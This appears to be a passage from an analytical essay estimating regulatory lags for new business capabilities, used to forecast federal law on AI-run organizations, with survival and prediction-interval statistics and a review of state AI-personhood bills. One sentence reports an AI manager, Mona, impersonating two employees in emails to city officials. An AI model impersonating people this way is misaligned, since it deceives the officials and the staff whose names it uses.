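The share starts at 100 percent. Generative AI leaves the count after 4 years, which does not change the share. When Congress regulates radio at 7 years, 11 cases remain, so the share falls to 10/11, or 90.9 percent. Later values are calculated in the same way.

| Lag (years) | Cases still waiting | Event | Share still unregulated |
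|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | Generative AI censored | 100% |
| 7 | 11 | Radio broadcasting regulated | 90.9% |
| 8 | 10 | Trusts regulated | 81.8% |
| 12 | 9 | Airlines regulated | 72.7% |
| 14 | 8 | Securities regulated | 63.6% |
| 16 | 7 | Crypto exchanges censored | 63.6% |
| 19 | 6 | Computer intrusion regulated | 53.0% |
| 28 | 5 | High-frequency trading censored | 53.0% |
| 29 | 4 | Swaps regulated | 39.8% |
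| 30 | 3 | Platforms censored | 39.8% |
| 57 | 2 | Railroads regulated | 19.9% |
| 58 | 1 | Cars regulated | 0% |

The median lag is 29 years if we include the four cases that Congress has not dealt with, and 16.5 years if we drop them.

However, a small change in the data could lower the median from 29 years to 19. After 19 years the share still unregulated is 53 percent, only just above half, and the next law in the table comes ten years later. With these dates, the median must fall between 17.5 and 43 years, a more reliable result that requires no statistical method. The median of the twelve would be 17.5 years if Congress regulated all four capabilities immediately, and 43 years, halfway between swaps and railroads, if it never regulated any of them.

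The method also assumes that a censored case is as likely to lead to a law as the others that waited as long. This is doubtful here, because all four censored capabilities began after 1995 and all eight finished ones began before 1982. If Congress now passes such laws more slowly, the old cases make the estimate too short for a new capability.

### Statutes that might change the coding

Crypto exchanges came closest to leaving the censored group. In July 2025 the House voted 294 to 134 to pass the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which would give the industry its first comprehensive federal rules (Axios, *House passes sweeping crypto market structure bill*, 2025). A Senate committee approved it by 15 to 9 in May 2026 (Office of Senator Lummis, *Lummis Releases Updated Clarity Act Text*), and Senate Republicans released a merged text in July. On September 15 the full Senate voted 49 to 50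 on opening debate, eleven votes short of the 60 needed, according to Mudrex, a crypto trading company. Had the bill become law in 2026, the lag for crypto exchanges would have been 16 years, and the median for all twelve cases would have fallen from 29 years to 19.

Congress did pass the GENIUS Act in July 2025. Web3 Canada's *CLARITY Act Explained* describes its subject as the issuing of stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold a fixed value. An exchange is a different business, so the act doesn't end that lag. The other three capabilities have partial statutes too:

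- The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It regulates one use of generative AI and leaves the rest alone.
- A 1998 law restricts what websites may collect from children under 13, only two years after the start date for platforms.
- The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 banned "spoofing", placing orders in futures markets with the intention of cancelling them. High-frequency traders have gone to prison for it, but people can also do it by hand.

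Counting any one of these three laws, or the GENIUS Act, as the end event would lower the median to 19 years. Counting all four would leave no censored cases and give a median of 13 years. The stricter coding is more consistent with the rest of the table. Congress passed a law in 1873 on how long railroads could keep livestock in their cars without rest, food and water, but nobody dates railroad regulation from it. A careful coder could still disagree about platforms, since the law on children's data applies to much of what they do.

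Regulators may still supervise the practice in a censored case. The SEC has regulated high-frequency traders under its older powers, for example by requiring brokers in 2010 to put risk controls on the orders they send to exchanges. The 28 years measure only how long Congress has gone without passing a statute aimed at the practice.

### Capabilities that never reach a law

The Kaplan–Meier estimate corrects for pending cases only if they are in the table. Even the four censored capabilities are there because the EU regulated them, so a capability that neither Congress nor the EU has restricted could not have been included.

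Some capabilities may never be regulated, even though the share still unregulated falls to zero in the last line of the calculation. It reaches zero only because the longest lag in the table happens to end in a law. If a better search found two more capabilities that companies had used for sixty years without a federal statute, the median lag would rise from 29 years to 57. If it found seven, more than half of the cases would still be unregulated after 58 years, and the median could not be calculated from the data.

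Other capabilities disappear before any rule is ready, so historians looking for final rules would miss them. OSHA dropped its work on glycol ethers, a group of solvents that can harm fertility, because companies were making and using less of them. ISHN's *No standards for TB or glycol ethers* notes that they were once common in car refinishing, paints, printing inks and semiconductor plants. OSHA also withdrew a proposal on indoor air quality in 2001. According to OSHA's *Indoor Air Quality* (2001), many state and local governments and private employers had already acted against smoking at work.

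Tuberculosis shows how hard it can be to say that a case is over. OSHA began work on a standard for exposed workers in 1993, proposed one in 1997 and withdrew it on December 31, 2003. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Tuberculosis* (2003) explains that infection rates had fallen steeply. Exposed workers came under the agency's general respirator standard instead. OSHA later drafted a broader rule on infectious diseases, which it expected to cover tuberculosis. Safety+Health's *OSHA withdraws infectious disease rule amid Trump administration’s regulatory review* reports that the agency withdrew that rule in January 2025. More than thirty years after the work began, there was still no separate tuberculosis standard.

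OSHA dropped the tuberculosis and glycol ether rules because the hazards had shrunk, which made a rule less likely. Entering such cases as censored at the date of withdrawal would misuse Kaplan and Meier's method, which assumes that cases leaving the count would have been regulated at the same rate as those that stayed. Statisticians instead treat the end of the hazard as a competing event, a second way for the wait to end, and estimate the chance of each outcome separately. For AI-run organizations, the competing event would be the businesses failing or their owners returning them to human managers before any legislature acts, which is a real possibility given the year the Stockholm café has had.

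To include the missing cases, a researcher could list every new business practice that congressional committees held hearings on in, say, 1975, and follow each one until it was regulated by statute or disappeared, or up to the present if neither happened. The hearings took place before anyone knew which practices Congress would regulate, so the outcome could not have influenced the list. Practices too obscure for a hearing would still be missing, but their absence matters little for a forecast about AI-run organizations, since legislators are already discussing AI managers.

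### Rules made before the capability exists

Lists of lags also leave out laws that arrive early, which makes legislatures look slower than they are. The selection rule proposed earlier has this fault because it excludes any capability that a law already restricted when companies began using it.

Supersonic passenger flight is a clear example of a missing case. Congress passed a law on aircraft noise and sonic booms in 1968, and the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973. Concorde did not carry paying passengers until 1976, so the lag under the table's rule is minus 8 years. Adding this one case with a lag of zero would lower the Kaplan–Meier median from 29 years to 19.

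Leaving out early laws is defensible for capabilities that companies already use widely, because it is too late to regulate those in advance. But only a few tiny AI-run organizations exist, so a legislature could still pass a law before they spread.

Four states have enacted laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, the status that lets a human being or company own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Idaho acted in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary that opposes these laws, counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022.

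The first of these laws, Idaho's, had little to do with AI. It predates ChatGPT and also covers environmental entities, animals and inanimate objects, and most of the debate at the time was about environmentalism and animal rights. Several later bills in other states copied their definitions from Utah's law. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* describes one in Washington State, which a representative introduced after voters in Everett gave a river legal rights. The bill lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

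Tennessee's law comes closer to the subject. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the appointment of AI systems as corporate chief executives among the reasons for it. But according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the act only clarifies that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. It does not mention who may run a company.

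Bills in Ohio and Missouri go further, but neither state was among the four with enacted laws when AI Frontiers reviewed them in September 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prohibit AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company and would void any such appointment. The Missouri Senate's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* contains almost the same words. Both bills would also make owners responsible for harm their systems cause and require them to keep "proper oversight and control measures" and to notify the authorities after a death, serious injury or major property damage.

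Oversight requires that an outsider be able to find out how an organization behaves and then make it change. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, though weak, partly met this standard because it created a commission that could demand annual reports from railroads and order them to stop unlawful practices. The four enacted state laws don't meet it, because they give officials no right to information and no power to intervene. AI systems already lacked legal personhood, so the laws' immediate effect is mainly to stop judges from granting it. AI Frontiers points out that the laws leave open whether a company, which is already a legal person, may be run by agents that are not.

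If Andon Market were in Tennessee, Luna could keep running it as before. The lab holds the lease and employs the staff, so the arrangement doesn't require Luna to be a person.

In Ohio, the bill would forbid Luna from serving as a manager, though perhaps with little practical effect. The lab could give a human employee the title and have that person approve Luna's recommendations, much as humans at the lab carried out the dismissal in August. The shop would then comply with the law but remain an AI-run organization, since Luna would still make most of the decisions. A ban on AI officers could even make such organizations harder to find, since none of them would list an AI system as a manager.

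The duties on owners are the more promising part of the bill. A company that knows it will pay for harm its system causes has a reason to supervise that system. But the bill creates no agency or inspections, and a court would usually consider whether supervision was adequate only after an injured person sued. Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city officials, but this would not have triggered the duty to notify because it injured nobody and destroyed nothing. Ohio's bill would also protect parent companies from liability unless the injured person could show, for instance, that the owners had deliberately left a subsidiary without enough money to pay damages. This protection matters because every AI-run business so far is part of another company.

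Some opponents of these laws think personhood would improve accountability. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work AI Frontiers cites, argue that an advanced AI system able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose, so courts could penalize it directly. Nobody has tested whether an AI system would respond to a fine as a company does. The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma, which passed the state's House 94 to 2, worries instead that personhood would let companies blame their software for accidents.

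The EU has a stronger claim to have acted early. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, puts AI systems that hire, dismiss or evaluate workers in its high-risk category and requires that humans be able to oversee them. Legislators adopted this substantive rule about one thing AI managers do before Andon Labs opened its first vending machine. The rule doesn't cover most of the other decisions that make an organization AI-run, such as what to sell, how much to borrow or when to close.

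The forecast should therefore count AI-run organizations as unregulated at the end of 2026, entirely in the United States and for most of what they do in the EU. The Ohio bill would be the first American law aimed directly at AI managers, but passing it would not change the American entry because the table counts only federal statutes. None of the state personhood laws is set to expire, so they will probably remain in force however much the organizations change. Legislators who have already voted on "robot CEOs" may also feel less need to return to the subject, in which case an early law would delay effective oversight.

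## What a dozen or a few dozen cases can show

The median lag in the twelve-case table is 15 years, or 29 if only action by Congress counts and the estimate allows for the censored cases. The forecast concerns one new case, which may fall far from either median, so a forecaster has to separate uncertainty about the average lag from uncertainty about the lag in the next case.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they pool trials of a drug. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine. On a 60-point depression scale, patients who took the drug improved on average by 3.57 points more than patients on a placebo, with a 95 percent interval for that average of 2.17 to 4.97. For the effect in a new, similar group of patients, the widest interval ran from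 a benefit of 8.1 points to a harm of almost one point. The drug clearly works on average, but it might do nothing for some groups. This forecast needs the second kind of interval, called a prediction interval, which should contain the next case with a stated probability.

Even experts confuse the range for an average with the range for individual cases. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw only the uncertainty about an average could greatly overestimate a treatment's effect, while those who also saw how much individual outcomes varied judged it more accurately. Someone told that the average regulatory lag is between 11 and 22 years will probably make the same mistake and expect a law on AI-run organizations within that range.

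### A range that assumes no distribution

The simplest prediction interval runs from the shortest earlier lag to the longest, here 2 to 58 years. It requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance gives reason to expect a longer lag from one than from another. The lag for AI-run organizations would be the thirteenth case, added to the twelve in the table. If all thirteen are exchangeable, the new lag has a 1/13 chance of being the longest and a 1/13 chance of being the shortest, so it falls outside the interval with probability 2/13, or 15 percent. For *n* earlier cases the probability is 2/(*n* + 1), which is 5 percent for 36 cases.

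The argument also applies to the gaps between cases. In order, the twelve lags are 2, 7, 8, 12, 13, 14, 16, 19, 26, 29, 57 and 58 years, and the next lag has a 1/13 chance of falling into each of the thirteen gaps, counting those below 2 and above 58. It has a 3/13 (23 percent) chance of being shorter than 8 years and a 4/13 (31 percent) chance of being shorter than 12, so the chance of a law within ten years is between those figures. The rule is crude, since it gives the single year between 12 and 13 as much probability as the 28 years between 29 and 57. It also can't be used to estimate how far beyond 58 years a lag might run.

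Statisticians have argued about this rule since 1939, when Harold Jeffreys proposed it for predicting a third observation from two. Ronald Fisher objected that it gave frequencies under imagined repetition and was not a full account of what to believe. In *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) follow the dispute through to conformal prediction, which uses the same ranking argument to put error ranges around the output of machine-learning models. They largely side with the critics. If someone treats the rule's outputs as beliefs and keeps updating them on new evidence, the probabilities can contradict one another. For some events, the rule gives a lower probability before a piece of news than it would after any version of that news, and a bettor could exploit the difference to guarantee a profit. Datta and colleagues recommend using conformal ranges as a final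 check on a forecast made by other means. For regulatory lags, the 15 percent is therefore a fair test of a finished forecast but a poor starting point for one that somebody updates every year.

The 15 percent is also an average over all the tables that history might have produced. If the lags were independent draws from one distribution, about one in twelve tables of this size would have a range that covered less than 70 percent of that distribution, and roughly one in eight would have a range that covered more than 95 percent. Nobody can tell from a table alone how much its range covers. Mátrai and colleagues found the same unevenness when they simulated sets of five medical studies. With the best method, 60 percent of the intervals meant to cover 95 percent of the true effects covered more than 99 percent, and a few intervals with very low coverage brought the average back down to 95.

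### Fitting a curve to the twelve lags

A forecaster who assumes a shape for the distribution can get an interval with any chosen probability. The lognormal distribution is a natural choice for lags, which cannot be negative and are sometimes very long. Lags are lognormal if their logarithms follow the ordinary bell curve. The natural logarithm of a number is the exponent to which *e* (about 2.718) must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 2 is 0.69 and the logarithm of 58 is 4.06. Equal ratios are equal distances on this scale, so going from 5 years to 10 is as large a step as going from 25 to 50.

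The logarithms of the twelve lags have a mean of 2.738 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 0.930. Raising *e* to the power of the mean gives 15.5 years, which is the geometric mean of the lags and close to their median. The prediction interval for the next lag is

*e* to the power of [*x̄* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)],

where *x̄* is the mean of the logarithms, *s* is their standard deviation and *n* is the number of cases. The multiplier *t* comes from a standard table and depends on the number of cases and the probability wanted. For an 80 percent interval from twelve cases it is 1.363. The product to the right of the ± sign is then 1.363 × 0.930 × 1.041, or 1.32, and *e* to that power is 3.74. Dividing 15.5 by 3.74 gives the lower end of the interval, about 4 years, and multiplying gives the upper end, about 58.

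More cases would help little because they shrink only one of the two terms under the square root. The 1 represents how much individual lags differ, and adding cases doesn't change it. The 1/*n* represents the uncertainty about their average, and with twelve cases it is already only a twelfth. The table below assumes that additional cases would have the same geometric mean and spread as the first twelve.

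| Number of cases | 80% interval for the average (years) | 80% interval for the next case (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 to 22 | 4.1 to 58 |
| 36 | 13 to 19 | 4.5 to 53 |
| Unlimited | 15.5 exactly | 4.7 to 51 |

Tripling the number of cases would take years of archival work and would narrow an interval of more than fifty years by about five years. Using less varied cases would narrow it far more. Twelve lags with half the spread on a logarithmic scale would give an interval of 8 to 30 years.

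Much of the spread comes from generative AI, which has a lag of 2 years. Without it, the geometric mean rises to 18.6 years and the interval narrows to 7 to 51 years. The upper end barely moves because the long lags for railroads and cars are still in the sample. At higher probabilities, the interval depends increasingly on the assumed curve. The 95 percent interval from all twelve cases runs from just under 2 years to 130 years, which is more than twice the longest lag in the table.

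### Why twelve cases count as fewer

These calculations treat the twelve lags as independent, but some of them share causes. The last four end with laws that the EU passed within about ten years of one another, and the habits of that one institution may have affected all four. The same Congress passed the Air Commerce Act and the Radio Act, nine months apart. Anger at railroads and other large combinations of companies contributed to both the Interstate Commerce Act and the Sherman Act, and the 2008 financial crisis contributed to both the Dodd–Frank Act and MiFID II.

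Researchers who sample patients by clinic or pupils by class have a standard correction for this. It uses the intra-cluster correlation, *r*, which is the share of all the variation that lies between clusters. If members of a cluster are no more alike than strangers, *r* is 0, and if they are identical it is 1. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, explain that the effective sample size runs from the number of individuals, when *r* is 0, down to the number of clusters, when *r* is 1. For *n* cases in clusters of *m*, it is

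*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

A cluster size of three is a rough compromise between the pairs of American laws and the group of four EU laws. With a correlation of 0.3 between cases in the same cluster, the twelve cases provide as much information as 12/(1 + 2 × 0.3), or 7.5, independent cases.

The correlation of 0.3 is a guess, and the medical evidence supports it only loosely. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations found in practice between 0 and 0.20. Littenberg and MacLean calculated 112 correlations for diabetes patients at 73 medical practices in the Vermont area and found a median of only 0.0185. But the highest, 0.288, was for whether a patient's kidney test was up to date, and the practice orders that test. A legislature likewise decides when to pass a law, so the highest figure is probably a better guide than the median. The twelve cases would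 be worth 10 independent ones at a correlation of 0.1 and 6 at a correlation of 0.5.

The lags show little sign of clustering. The four that end with EU laws range from 2 to 26 years, and the lag was 57 years for railroads and 8 for trusts. A burst of lawmaking brings the end dates closer together, but the lags still differ if the capabilities began at different times. A dozen cases are too few to measure the correlation, so 7.5 is best treated as a cautious allowance for it.

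This allowance matters more for the average than for the next case. Using 7.5 instead of 12 in the lognormal formula widens the interval for the average from 11–22 years to about 10–25 years, while the interval for the next case changes only from 4–58 years to 4–63 years. Under the simpler rule, the chance that the next lag falls outside the range of the earlier ones rises from 15 percent to about 24 percent.

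### The chance of a law in any one year

The intervals so far use all twelve end dates, including the four from the EU. For Congress alone, four of the cases are censored, and a convenient way to use them is to estimate a hazard, the probability per year that an unregulated capability becomes regulated. The estimate is the number of laws divided by the total years the capabilities went without one.

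Eight of the twelve capabilities went a combined 204 years before Congress regulated them, and the other four had gone a combined 78 years without a law by the end of 2026. That makes 8 laws in 282 case-years, a hazard of 2.8 percent a year. If the hazard *h* stays constant, the chance of a law within ten years is 1 − *e*^(−10*h*), or about 25 percent. With only eight events, the 95 percent interval for the hazard runs from 1.2 to 5.6 percent a year, which puts the ten-year chance between about 12 and 43 percent. Allowing for shared causes among the laws would widen these ranges.

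The assumption of a constant hazard hides how the chance changes with a capability's age. Splitting the 282 years by age gives these rates:

| Years since the start | Laws | Case-years | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 2 | 109 | 1.8% |
| 10 to 20 | 3 | 71 | 4.2% |
| More than 20 | 3 | 102 | 2.9% |

Congress regulated none of the twelve capabilities in its first six years. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 18 percent for the first ten years is therefore a better guide for a brand-new capability than the estimate of 25 percent, which assumes a constant hazard. The difference could still be luck, because two or three laws in each row are too few to establish a pattern.

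Regulatory laws also tend to come in bursts, which a constant hazard averages out. Congress passed the Securities Act four years after the crash of 1929 and the Dodd–Frank Act two years after the crisis of 2008. The chance of such a law may have been well under 2.8 percent in an ordinary year, and it was much higher after a crash. If AI-run organizations follow this pattern, the chance of a law within ten years depends heavily on whether one of them causes a public disaster in that time.

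The average may also hide permanent differences between capabilities. Suppose half of them have a hazard of 10 percent a year and half have a hazard of 1 percent. Congress regulates most of the first half within twenty years, so nearly all the capabilities still unregulated by then belong to the second. Anyone who applied the average rate to them would expect laws far too soon.

### An event that has not happened yet

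Dividing events by years doesn't work for something that has never happened, because it gives a hazard of zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way around this, using the sunrise as his example. Suppose we know only that the sun has risen on each of *N* days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success and assumed at the start that all values of that probability were equally likely. The chance of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is his rule of succession, and it is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For an event that has not occurred in *N* trials, the chance on the next trial is 1/(*N* + 2).

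The rule gives sensible results after a long wait. Internet platforms had gone 30 years without a federal statute by the end of 2026, so the rule gives a 1/32 chance (about 3 percent) of one in 2027 and a 24 percent chance of one within ten years. For AI-run organizations, the results are implausibly high. If the count starts in 2025, only one full year had passed without a federal statute by the end of 2026, so the rule gives a 1/3 chance of one in 2027 and an 83 percent chance of one by the end of 2036.

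Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found the same fault while estimating when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Applied from 1956, when the field began, Laplace's rule gave a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten. Its answers also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year figure falls to 83 percent if each trial lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99 percent if each lasts a month.

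Davidson's repair keeps the structure of the rule but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule fixes it at one half, and Davidson estimates it from reference classes.
- The number of virtual successes sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. A low number means that failures reduce it quickly.
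- The start time is the point from which failures count as evidence.
- The trial definition is usually a calendar year, though it could also be an amount of research or computing.

If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who sees no rain for ten days in an unfamiliar country. With one virtual success, a traveller who first expected rain on half of all days would lower the chance of rain to 1/12. A traveller who started at 1/50 would lower it only to 1/60, because ten dry days would not surprise them.

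For AGI, the reference classes included eleven ambitious projects that scientific fields had completed in a median of 75 years, and notable open mathematical conjectures, about one in 170 of which had been solved each year. Davidson preferred a first-trial probability of about 1/300, though anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 seemed reasonable. Combining this with other versions of the calculation gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, which looks low in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) identifies the choice of reference classes as the part that matters most, and the formula cannot correct for a poor choice.

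The regulatory record gives a first-trial probability more directly. Eight laws in 282 case-years is about 1/35 a year. With one virtual success and one year already past, the chance of a federal statute on AI-run organizations in 2027 is 1/36. The chance of going ten years without one is 35/36 × 36/37 × … × 44/45 = 35/45, so the chance of a law by the end of 2036 is 22 percent. Starting instead from the Kaplan–Meier median of 29 years gives a first-trial probability of 1/30, because with one virtual success that value gives an even chance of success within 29 trials. The chance of a law by the end of 2036 is then 25 percent.

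Davidson suggests using more virtual successes when the past cases closely resemble both the new case and one another, and fewer when they are mixed. Eight similar laws might justify a value of 8, but a value near 1 is easier to defend for railroads, swaps and telephone hackers. The choice hardly matters over ten years, since a value of 8 also gives 25 percent. But if thirty years passed without a law, the chance of one in the following year would be 1/65 with one virtual success and about 1/39 with eight.

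In the repaired model, the underlying chance is still the same in every trial. A federal law has to pass through several stages, including hearings, committees and votes in both chambers, so its chance should start low. Davidson tested models of AGI in which researchers had to complete several steps in turn. The yearly chance began very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined, and after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. That similarity is reassuring for AGI, which people had pursued since 1956, but AI-run organizations are only a year or two old, and the two kinds of model differ most in those early years.

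### What thousands of cases would add

Reference class forecasting became known through studies with far larger samples. Välilä (2024) reports in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* that Flyvbjerg's collection has grown to more than 16,000 projects of 25 types. An early analysis used 258 transport projects, and a later one used 2,062 projects in eight sectors. With 258 exchangeable cases, the chance that the next case falls outside the range of the earlier ones is below 1 percent.

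As the lognormal formula shows, adding cases improves the next forecast only slightly if they vary as much as before. A large database is useful mainly because it can be divided by type. Sixteen thousand projects of 25 types average 640 per type, so someone planning a railway can leave out dams and software and still have plenty of cases, probably with a narrower spread. Dividing the twelve regulatory lags by type leaves groups of two or three.

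Researchers also measure every project the same way, comparing the construction cost forecast at the time of the decision with the actual cost and, where the data exist, doing the same for demand in the first year of operation. Välilä points out that this uniformity limits the database, which leaves out operating costs and wider benefits because comparable figures are hard to get. It is therefore better evidence about forecasting errors than about whether the projects were worth building. Researchers compiling a large collection of regulatory lags would be under similar pressure to record first statutes, which are easy to date, and to leave out whether anyone enforced them. Outsiders also cannot freely inspect Flyvbjerg's data, so its entries are harder to dispute than the dates in a table of twelve cases.

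Countries copy their neighbours and inherit institutions from one another, so hundreds of lags collected by counting more countries would not be hundreds of independent cases. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) found that geographic closeness or shared cultural ancestry often explained more than half of the differences between countries in economic development and cultural values. When the researchers reanalysed twelve published correlations with controls for these links, half were compatible with no relationship. They did not study the timing of laws, though governments copy laws quite openly.

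Suppose a researcher dated all twelve capabilities in 50 countries, and the lags for each capability had a correlation of 0.3 across countries. The 600 lags would carry about as much information as 38 independent cases, since 600/(1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 38. Adding more countries could not raise that number above 40.

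## Combining cases that differ in kind

The calculations so far have treated a railroad and a generative AI model as two draws from one distribution. A forecaster who doubts this will want to use only the cases most like AI-run organizations, but must then decide which similarities matter. AI-run organizations use AI, and the one AI case in the table had a lag of 2 years. They are also a new way of controlling companies, as trusts were, and trusts had a lag of 8 years. They depend on computers, and the five capabilities in the table that also do have a median lag of 16 years. If AI-run organizations come to dominate markets that other people depend on, they will resemble railroads, trusts and internet platforms, which have a median lag of 26 years.

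Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which past cases to forecast from the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, outcomes differ between the classes, and the data alone do not show which class to use. Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem, because a class that matches AI-run organizations in every respect contains only AI-run organizations, which have no outcome yet.

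Courts face the same difficulty. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, discusses the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, who had smuggled heroin through a New York airport. To estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier, undetected trips, the court used the average amount found on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and the average for toll collectors would presumably have been close to zero.

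### Why a different view of probability does not help

The problem is most obvious for people who define probability as frequency, since every frequency is relative to some class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that most other interpretations of probability have versions of it too. The classical interpretation divides the possibilities into equally likely ones, so its answers depend on how they are divided. The logical interpretation measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, so its answers depend on which evidence is considered. The propensity interpretation treats a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, so somebody has to decide which features belong to the set-up.

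Subjectivists, who regard probabilities as degrees of belief, can avoid the problem of choosing a reference class by accepting any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek objected that this leaves it unclear why anyone should act on a probability. If subjectivists instead require beliefs to fit known frequencies, they have to choose a class too.

Hájek's answer was that every probability is conditional. A law by 2036 has one probability given that the capability uses AI and another given that it is a form of company, and neither is the single true one. He conceded that this leaves the practical problem unsolved, because a decision-maker still has to choose which condition to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* applies his argument to medicine. If a doctor tells a patient that the chance of a stroke within five years is 10 percent, that figure depends on which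 patients the doctor counts as similar.

### One prediction or many

The problem is easier for someone who makes thousands of predictions. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, consider two models that predict which hospital patients will soon be readmitted. The models may rely on different reference classes and disagree about many patients, but researchers can use the disagreements to test them. Suppose the first model predicts an average readmission rate of 30 percent for one large group of patients and the second predicts 20 percent. If 29 percent are readmitted, the second model is wrong about that group, and correcting it reduces its overall error. Researchers can then look for the next group on which the models disagree. Because the error can't fall below zero, the corrections eventually stop, and by then the models nearly agree.

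In Roth and Tolbert's example, two fairly accurate models need roughly 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 data points to agree within five percentage points on 95 percent of cases. This is realistic for a hospital system or an insurer.

Forecasts of when the first federal statute on AI-run organizations will pass can be checked against only one outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives a 25 percent chance of a law by the end of 2036 and another gives 60 percent. Neither forecast would be proved wrong, whether or not a law passed. A law would be only 2.4 times as likely under the higher forecast as under the lower one, and the absence of a law would be only about 1.9 times as likely under the lower forecast. Even a million AI-run organizations would not provide more outcomes to check, since one statute could cover them all.

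### Features that plausibly change the lag

The data don't show which class to use, so a forecaster has to rely partly on ideas about what makes legislatures act. One likely influence is whether companies want a law. By 1926 American radio stations were drowning out one another's signals and needed someone to allocate frequencies, while the aviation industry hoped federal safety standards would persuade the public to fly. A sudden crisis also matters, as it did for securities and swaps.

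Visible victims have a less reliable effect on the wait for regulation. About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads when Congress passed the car safety law in 1966, but more than 30,000 had died in most years since 1930. An existing agency can shorten or lengthen the wait. The Interstate Commerce Commission already existed and could take on telephones in 1910, but the SEC's older powers over high-frequency trading have given Congress less reason to pass a statute. The wait also varies by country, and Britain regulated railroads decades before the United States did.

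Five yes-or-no features have 32 possible combinations, far too many for twelve cases. A simpler approach is to group cases by what seems to have prompted the law. The averages below are geometric means, as in the lognormal calculation.

- **Industry sought the law:** radio broadcasting (7 years) and airlines (12), with an average of 9.
- **The law followed a financial collapse:** crypto exchanges (13), securities (14) and swaps (29), with an average of 17.
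- **The law followed a long public grievance:** trusts (8), internet platforms (26), railroads (57) and cars (58), with an average of 29.

Computer intrusion, high-frequency trading and generative AI don't fit clearly into any of these groups. The pattern is plausible for the other nine cases, since a legislature should act sooner when the industry asks for a law than when it opposes one.

### Groups drawn after the outcomes are known

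This grouping looks better than it should because the lags were known before anyone drew the groups. Two of the labels also partly describe the lag itself. A grievance counts as long only if it went without a remedy for a long time. Congress regulated swaps soon after the 2008 crisis, so their 29-year lag mostly measures the time until a crisis occurred.

Some cases may also be in the wrong group. The European Commission proposed its crypto law in September 2020, two years before the exchange FTX collapsed, so the collapse can't have prompted the proposal. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that railroad managers came to want federal regulation, though other historians disagree. Moving railroads to the group of industries that sought regulation would raise that group's average lag from 9 years to 17, the same as the average for cases that followed a financial collapse.

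Even with the original placements, the evidence for real differences is weak. If the three groups did not truly differ, chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in four. A deliberately meaningless grouping, by the number of words in each capability's name, gives stronger apparent evidence. The five capabilities with one-word names in the table (railroads, trusts, airlines, cars and swaps) have an average lag of 25 years, while the seven with longer names average 11. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in seven.

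Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, proposed a more disciplined way to choose: when the two sides in a lawsuit offer different classes, the court could compare them with the formulas that statisticians use to choose between models. A class that is too narrow reproduces accidents of the past and predicts badly, like a curve that bends to pass through every data point. One that is too broad is like a straight line through curved data. The formulas balance these two errors. The Akaike information criterion, for example, rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for each estimated parameter. Cheng claims only that this method ranks the proposed classes, not that it finds the best possible one. A ranking is enough for a court that has to decide between two parties.

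Twelve cases are too few for this method. For the nine grouped cases, the ordinary Akaike formula scores a single class and the three groups almost equally, but the version that statisticians recommend for small samples favours the single class by 8 points, a wide margin on this scale. Neither version accounts for the fact that somebody drew the groups after seeing the lags. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that such formulas can't correct for overfitting when knowledge of the data helped to shape the model.

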